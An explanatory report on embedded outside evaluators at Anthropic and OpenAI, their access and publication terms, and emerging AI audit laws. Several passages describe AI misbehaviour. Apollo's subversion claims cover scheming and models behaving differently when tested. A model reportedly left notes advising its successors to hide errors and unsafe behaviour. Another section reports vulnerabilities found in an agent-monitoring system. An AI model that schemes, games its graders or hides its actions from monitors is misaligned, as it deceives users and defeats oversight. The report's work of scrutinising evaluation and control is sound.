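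METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto a finding, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. Examples in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture (the design of the network inside a model). METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and dispute the decision to remove it, as long as it does not reveal the information.

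NDTV describes the same categories as off limits to the team, which would be a tighter restriction. Evaluators who can see a detail of the architecture can publish a conclusion based on it while withholding the detail, but if they cannot see it, readers lose the conclusion too.

The difference could affect a risk assessment. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a new design let the model do more of this reasoning without writing it out, monitoring would catch less, and an evaluator who did not know about the design might not understand why.

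Giving outsiders this much access also creates a security risk for Anthropic. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available AI models earlier that year and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The evaluators can keep confidential material on Anthropic's laptops, which probably reduces the risk.

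### Three levels of access

Anthropic is developing three levels of outside evaluation. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level when the company announced the scheme.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public | None named in October 2026 |
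| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Starting with limited terms is a reasonable way to build trust, but the prospect of better ones gives SecureBio a reason not to offend the company. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to get them.

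Readers need to know the level behind any published review. A favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than an equally favourable one from METR, because Anthropic could have refused to let SecureBio publish a critical one. This is true even if Anthropic never refuses, because outsiders cannot know whether it has blocked any reviews.

Review of the August report is also divided by chapter. METR has reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio has the chapter on weapons. Anthropic wrote the report, so it decided which risks deserved a chapter and how the chapters fit together. METR's publication rights allow it to point out a gap between chapters, but the announced terms do not require anyone to look for one.

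### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison works well for access. An examiner who is there all year can follow a decision while managers are still making it and learns whom to ask when something looks wrong, whereas a reviewer who visits for a week sees mostly what the company has prepared.

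American bank examiners act for public authorities and have legal powers that METR's team lacks. They can inspect a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find unsafe practices, regulators can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. A bank cannot choose its regulator's examiners or make them leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR, negotiated the terms and has no legal duty to keep the team.

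Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential, METR can tell the public what it has found. Publicity is also the main way it can put pressure on Anthropic, so a redaction limits METR more than it would limit a regulator who can issue orders.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison with bank examiners is unfavourable to Anthropic for another reason. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Rotation helps because people who share an office with their hosts for years may start to see problems the way their hosts do. METR's six have only just arrived, but Anthropic will face this problem if the arrangement lasts.

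### Accenture and the open letter on independence

Anthropic announced a separate agreement with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether they act as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

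Accenture's advantage over METR is that it helps businesses and governments use AI and knows how their staff work with it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will also work with other AI developers in similar roles, which would let it compare their practices.

In September, Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. A month later, it said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty's evaluators may therefore see less, at least at first, than the September announcement suggested.

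The agreement also creates two conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies had already announced a joint group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture both an evaluation contract and sales to its other clients.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI models are based. The letter sets three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

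- AI companies that build the most advanced models do not own or govern it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business, unless its joint group with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. There is no sign that its pay depends on its findings. But a contractor that hopes for renewal has a reason to please its client even if the contract does not tie pay to results.

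Anthropic partly agrees with its critics about funding. It said it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent, but that in the long term, funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026) noted this admission and the lack of standards for such work in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Public funding would end Accenture's dependence on Anthropic for its evaluation fee, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling services built on Claude.

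METR is in a better financial position. As in the Hugging Face investigation, it accepts free use of companies' models but no payment for assessing risks, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It planned to use its own funds for the work inside Anthropic, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It could therefore survive financially if it lost any one company's goodwill, though it would also lose the access that much of its research depends on.

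Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This addresses corporate funding, but not friendships or donors' views, which the letter's three conditions do not cover either.

### Whether six people can examine a large laboratory

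"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell said of the METR team. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. Krell's company sells security services, but the size of the team relative to its workload supports his view.

Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in December 2025, according to Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, or about 500 for each of the six METR evaluators. If the evaluators divided the employees between them and spoke to each one for an hour, each evaluator would need more than twelve weeks of full-time work. Anthropic's work would also progress during that time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July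 and October 2026.

A small team of outside evaluators is much more likely to detect a widespread habit, such as staff regularly skipping a safety check, than one bad decision that left a single trace. Suppose the team can examine one in ten of the company's relevant records, chosen at random. If a problem appears in only one record, the team has a 10% chance of seeing it. If it appears in twenty records, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

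Evaluators also do better than random sampling if they know where to look. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. One person was enough because the question was narrow. Employees can help further by telling evaluators about problems, so the conditions for those conversations matter a lot.

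Krell wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. That would help, but a larger team would still need to tell readers what it had not examined. METR has promised that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". The report would be most useful if it listed the teams, models and decisions that the six examined next to those they had no time for or could not see.

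### What METR has published so far

METR published several assessments of Anthropic in the weeks after the announcement, but it did not present them as the work of the embedded team. On 20 October, it released its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. On 5 November, it released its review of the section on automated research and a much larger investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

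Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said in a post that the larger investigation had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, so its last two weeks overlapped with the new arrangement. The investigation is the best available evidence of what deep access to the company can reveal and what the public gets to read.

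METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but considered that number also very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

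Outsiders could not have produced METR's estimate of the acceleration on Anthropic's index of test scores. METR obtained 1.9, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published, because it could include unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Access also helped METR to discount informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

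The investigators had detailed data on training, computing power and test results, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. According to METR's account, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The index might also exaggerate the improvement, because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check.

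METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For this project, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that material was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points.

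McCandlish said the information was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. The second reason is serious, but the public cannot tell which reason explains a particular cut. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot at stake in what it disclosed. A second evaluator or a government body could read the unredacted version in confidence and judge whether the cuts were justified. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report.

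The embedded team's first report will show whether its terms are better in practice. The redaction categories described in news reports do not obviously cover information about what is speeding up Anthropic's research. If Anthropic removes such information anyway, METR can object publicly but cannot restore the text.

After the November findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed a danger threshold, "dramatic acceleration", in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models improve. METR cannot enforce that policy, and Anthropic had written in September that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

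## Four evaluators with separate questions at OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divided the assessment work among four organisations and gave each a separate question, whereas Anthropic let one outside team look broadly at the company. OpenAI announced its arrangement on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, examines whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
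- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in one large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an attempt scores well.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examines the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, analyses OpenAI's models during training.

The first assessments focus on training and on OpenAI's internal use of its models, which outsiders seldom see. Apollo had argued for this focus in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A test of the finished model comes too late for dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally, and Apollo wrote that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. It also shows little about how well the company monitors its models or responds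 to warning signs.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone detect it? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they miss? | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? |
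| Team size | Six | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Duration | Four months | Not found | Six weeks from early December | Not found |
| Access | Selected models, code, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without a definition |
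| Payment | Not found | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Not found |
| Right to publish | Two reports, after redaction | After redaction, under OpenAI's general terms | Own report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Can publish findings as the work progresses; limits not found |
| Audience | The public | Not found | The public, with an unredacted version for an OpenAI oversight committee | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

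The evaluators may have published some of the missing details elsewhere. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside evaluators and that some decline, so it is worth asking whether a particular evaluator was paid.

METR may choose what to look for, but only within the run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. A second METR assessment would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but in November the two organisations had not agreed on its scope.

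Goodfire will act more as a consultant than an inspector, helping OpenAI find and correct faults during training. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is not a fourth independent assessment of them.

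### Apollo's four claims

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its subject is subversion, a model's attempt to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the means of controlling them. Apollo will assess four claims.

| Claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | Models may have learned to subvert control, so a clean test result is less reassuring |
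| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | A model will attempt it in some circumstances, and OpenAI has to prevent those circumstances or rely on catching the attempt |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | At least one model has already tried, and OpenAI has to find out what it did and whether anyone noticed |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Finding no subversion in tests or records is weak evidence that there was none |

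If all four claims are true of the same models over the same period, they make a reasonable case that those models are not secretly working against OpenAI. In that case, training gave the models no reason to work against OpenAI, testers could not provoke them into it, nobody found an attempt in the records, and an attempt would probably have left visible traces.

The claim about detectable reasoning determines how strongly a lack of evidence counts against subversion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion during internal use, and that a search of the records finds nothing. The probability that an attempt occurred falls to about 1% if the search had a 90% chance of catching it, but only to about 8% if the search had a 20% chance.

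If the claim about training failed, Apollo would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to hide its behaviour, even if the model passed every test and had a clean record. Apollo would then need stronger evidence that hidden behaviour would be detected before it could rely on those results. If testers provoked subversion, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model would never attempt it, and would have to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the attempt.

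An attempt during internal use would disprove one claim but might support another. If OpenAI's monitors had flagged the attempt from the model's written reasoning, that would be some evidence that such reasoning can be detected. The argument would be much weaker if Apollo found an attempt the monitors had missed.

Apollo has reasons to doubt some of these claims. In earlier research, Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, and that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can come to favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. These findings do not determine what Apollo will conclude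 about another model, but they are a reason to examine the claim about training carefully.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo therefore knows the methods well, but it may now have to judge how well techniques from that joint work hold up, which complicates its position.

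The four claims also support a joint conclusion only if they cover the same thing. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo examines the incentives in only one stage of training, it cannot rule out that another stage rewarded subversion, and it cannot apply its findings to a different model that OpenAI's staff use every day. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, told EconoTimes that limited access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

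Even a strong result on all four claims would leave untested whether a person or program would read the model's reasoning in time and stop the model. Reasoning may be detectable only in the sense that a person who read it would recognise the danger.

### Who joins the answers, and what falls between them

The other three assessments could help Apollo. Apollo needs to know whether strong tests provoke subversion, and Transluce is examining how strong OpenAI's tests are. METR may find misbehaviour in training that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire might detect signs inside a model that never appear in its written reasoning, which would show a limit to what can be detected by reading that reasoning.

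No one appears to have the job of combining these findings, which is D's role in Hardwig's scheme. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI will therefore probably combine the findings itself, although it has a stake in the conclusion. The oversight committee that will receive Transluce's full report could do this more independently, but Transluce's terms do not give it the task of writing a joint conclusion.

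Whoever takes it on would need to check whether the evaluators had studied the same models. If Transluce found a gap in one set of tests and Apollo relied on a different set, the gap might not affect Apollo's conclusion. The evaluators could help by comparing their confidential findings before publishing, and OpenAI could allow this without giving any of them broader access.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, a model could pass Apollo's assessment in December, and staff could still skip a required check on another model in January.

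Past incidents are another gap. METR's proposal included analysing a company's internal incidents, with the Hugging Face attack as its example, but OpenAI's agreement covers a training run. The omission matters more if such incidents are common. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation yet, and the four pilots are not designed to test it.

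There is also no current assessment of how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models. OpenAI and Transluce plan to cover this in a follow-up lasting about eight weeks in early 2027. Until then, Transluce may find that a test is good without learning whether managers act on a bad result.

The evaluations only partly cover OpenAI's monitoring. On 3 December, OpenAI described three ways of checking alignment: fixed tests, monitoring of models at work, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI accepts that fixed tests cover only known risks. Transluce's pilot examines the quality of tests, and Apollo will look at monitoring where it bears on subversion. The broader examination of OpenAI's monitors depends on the second METR assessment.

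### Access to staff and records

Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises. OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because the evaluators will handle unreleased models, but the company could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. This would be easier to detect if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI had rejected and on which of the three grounds.

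Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, although it may suggest names. If another employee contacts the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. An employee therefore cannot privately report a concern about a manager through Apollo.

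Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging service. Reading its messages could show evaluators which problems worried the staff before anyone wrote an official account. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. To judge whether OpenAI was keeping to that agreement, Apollo would need to know roughly what it had not received.

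Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could then distinguish questions that Transluce investigated without finding a problem from those that OpenAI did not let it investigate.

### What the evaluators can publish

The terms are an improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. In 2025, the company published extracts from contracts that required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing their work. Results from unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, and Apollo and OpenAI have agreed that a finding cannot be redacted just because it is unfavourable.

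OpenAI can still ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which is a broad category because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Apollo may have to remove the evidence for a conclusion while keeping the conclusion. Both can tell readers how redactions affected their findings, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. If the tests worked well on released models but missed deception in the internal one, the public report could include only the good results. Transluce could disclose that the restriction had affected its conclusions, and that disclosure should make readers cautious about a favourable report.

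Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms the statement, in what the terms call an attestation. For example, if an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo might verify this from a gap in the monitor's records. If Apollo can't verify the statement and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

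This rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and readers can hold the company accountable for a formal statement. But if Apollo has no other evidence, OpenAI can keep a true and embarrassing statement out of the report, though its refusal would be public. The rule would be fairer if OpenAI had to respond by a fixed date and give a reason, so that it couldn't achieve the same result by delaying.

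### Appeals to the Safety and Security Committee

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. If those steps are not enough, Transluce can go to the committee directly.

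Transluce has no power to stop a model itself, but the committee will receive its complete findings, including those about internal models. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

How well this route works depends on what the committee does with the report. Its members may lack the time or technical knowledge to reassess the evidence. Transluce's terms do not require them to reply in public, so outsiders may never learn whether a serious finding led to a change. The committee could publish a short response to each report, with the technical details removed, to show that it considered the findings.

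### Disclosure under AEF-1

Transluce has promised to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its full name is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The standard includes a checklist on matters such as whether the developer controls the evaluator and whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. The answers help readers compare assessments done under different terms.

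Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard for defining conflicts of interest too narrowly. Its employment question covers people who work for both organisations at the same time, but not someone who left the developer last month or is discussing a job there. He cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job and the checklist answer was still "No". The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months.

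An evaluator's ties to a developer's competitors also matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not rule out the arrangement. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the investment does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers would still want to know about it if Goodfire published a comparison of the two companies' models.

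He also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing evaluators, a problem SecureBio also faces at Anthropic. Transluce hopes for a larger assessment in 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by committing to the second assessment before it sees the results of the first. Its protocols for the pilots also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods, which may address some of AEF-1's gaps on employment.

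### The promise of "employee-like" access

Critics judge the terms against Sam Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Apollo had called for "employee-equivalent access" in September, and EconoTimes reports that Apollo considered the pilot's terms below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway and called the pilot an ambitious first step.

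METR had also asked for more access in its October proposal. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the proposal called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. The magazine objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators examine or set different terms for each evaluator.

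Three former OpenAI safety researchers, whom the company had dismissed by 12 October, have made a related criticism. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz reports that they regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge that makes it easier for OpenAI to hide information.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company he watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised far more, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, and fails if a company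 hires them for a specific job.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether this justified dismissing them. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what they shared, with whom and under which rules. OpenAI had a legitimate complaint if they disclosed secrets that the investigation did not need, but if they gave evaluators information relevant to safety, the dismissals would suggest that the company's rules obstruct the work it has invited evaluators to do.

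Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from helping evaluators. An approved interviewee who is unsure how much it is safe to say may say less. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty with a written rule that protects employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers, uses the dismissals to argue against leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

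OpenAI defended the terms to NPR, saying that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said these evaluators were receiving deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that mattered most.

Both points have some merit. Apollo does not need every employee's messages to examine how a training run rewarded a model, and a narrow question gives six people a better chance of finishing in four months. But the lack of industry standards does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. Ahmad's defence also assumes that OpenAI knows which claims matter most, but an embedded evaluator is supposed to find problems the company has not thought of.

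## Auditors and expert panels created by law

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep giving access to the evaluators they chose. Legislators in California, Illinois and the European Union have begun to set rules for outside evaluations. California will register and approve auditors but does not yet require any company to hire one. EU law requires outside checks of some AI systems but lets the developers of most high-risk systems assess their own.

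### California's registry and verification organisations

California enacted two audit laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any certificates it holds, a description of its services and a written account of how it works. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the agency to publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors do not have to pass a test to register, so registration shows that they have accepted the rules but not that they do good work.

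The law requires an audit team to "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills that the audit's subject calls for, so nobody has to master both machine learning and medicines law. But an auditor who sent only lawyers to examine a model's behaviour would probably break the rule. The auditor chooses the team and so must know which specialists the question needs, which is part of what Hardwig's D has to know.

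AB 1405 also bars auditors from assessing a system they helped to design, or a company with which they have a relationship likely to impair their objectivity. Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned individuals from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, they may not seek or accept a job there while they are working on the audit, but they may do so as soon as that work ends.

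Even this weaker rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if the assessment had counted as an audit under the law. The assessment probably would not have counted, because METR was not checking whether Anthropic complied with Californian law.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. If they follow their profession's own rules, it counts them as meeting its requirements on independence and skills, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience checking whether a company does what it claims, but a board that oversees accountants may struggle to judge whether an audit team understood an AI model.

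Designation as a verification organisation should reveal more about an auditor's ability. Universities, non-profits, companies and individuals can apply, and must set out their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. Verifiers may charge market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on what they find.

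The agency has not yet written the detailed criteria. The law gives it until January 2028, but an executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well and may notice when a rival company proposes a rule in its own favour, but all their employers would benefit from an easy standard.

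### What a Californian audit establishes

SB 813 states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The wording refers to an audit having taken place and does not mention its result. A company could therefore cite an audit that found serious faults as evidence, although the injured person would presumably ask to see the report.

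An early version of the bill, included among the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have benefited developers more. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

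An auditor under AB 1405 must give the audited company a signed report with the evidence for its results. The report must identify anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access. The law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. Verification organisations must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found at each company.

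This secrecy also makes it harder to supervise the auditors. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors' employees can report misconduct and are protected from retaliation. But a careless audit with a favourable result may never lead to a complaint, because the company is satisfied and outsiders have not read the report.

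*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it also inspected a sample of audits each year, it could find weak ones without waiting for a complaint.

### What the governor's expert group recommended

In September 2026, Newsom asked four experts whether California should go further. One option, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, was to require developers of the most advanced models to host a verification organisation on their premises. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the experts as Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and regulation; Rob Reich, who studies the governance of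 technology; Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

A report published in November recommends that California set minimum safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

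News accounts of the recommendations do not mention a duty to host evaluators on site. But under the proposal, a regulator could read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published report on its research speed.

The group also wants officials to be able to shut down a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. A company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. Verifiers would not have this power, though their findings might well provide the evidence for a shutdown.

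CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk, which current state law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths. The harm from an agent that renewed a few wrong prescriptions in each of many clinics might never meet that definition. People who helped write the recommendations argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

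None of this is law yet, and California has dropped mandatory audits before. An earlier version of SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Illinois has a firmer timetable under SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028, a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors begins. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who must approve a model's release, better than they suit the models themselves, which developers may change within weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

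### How the European Union divides the assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. Before selling such a system, the provider, usually its developer, must show that it meets rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy, security and human oversight. For some systems, the provider must have this checked by a notified body, a testing organisation approved by a national authority.

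The table gives the main routes, with dates that reflect the Act's July 2026 amendments.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, exams and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems that fully follow official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
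| High-risk biometric systems that do not, or for which no such standards exist | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
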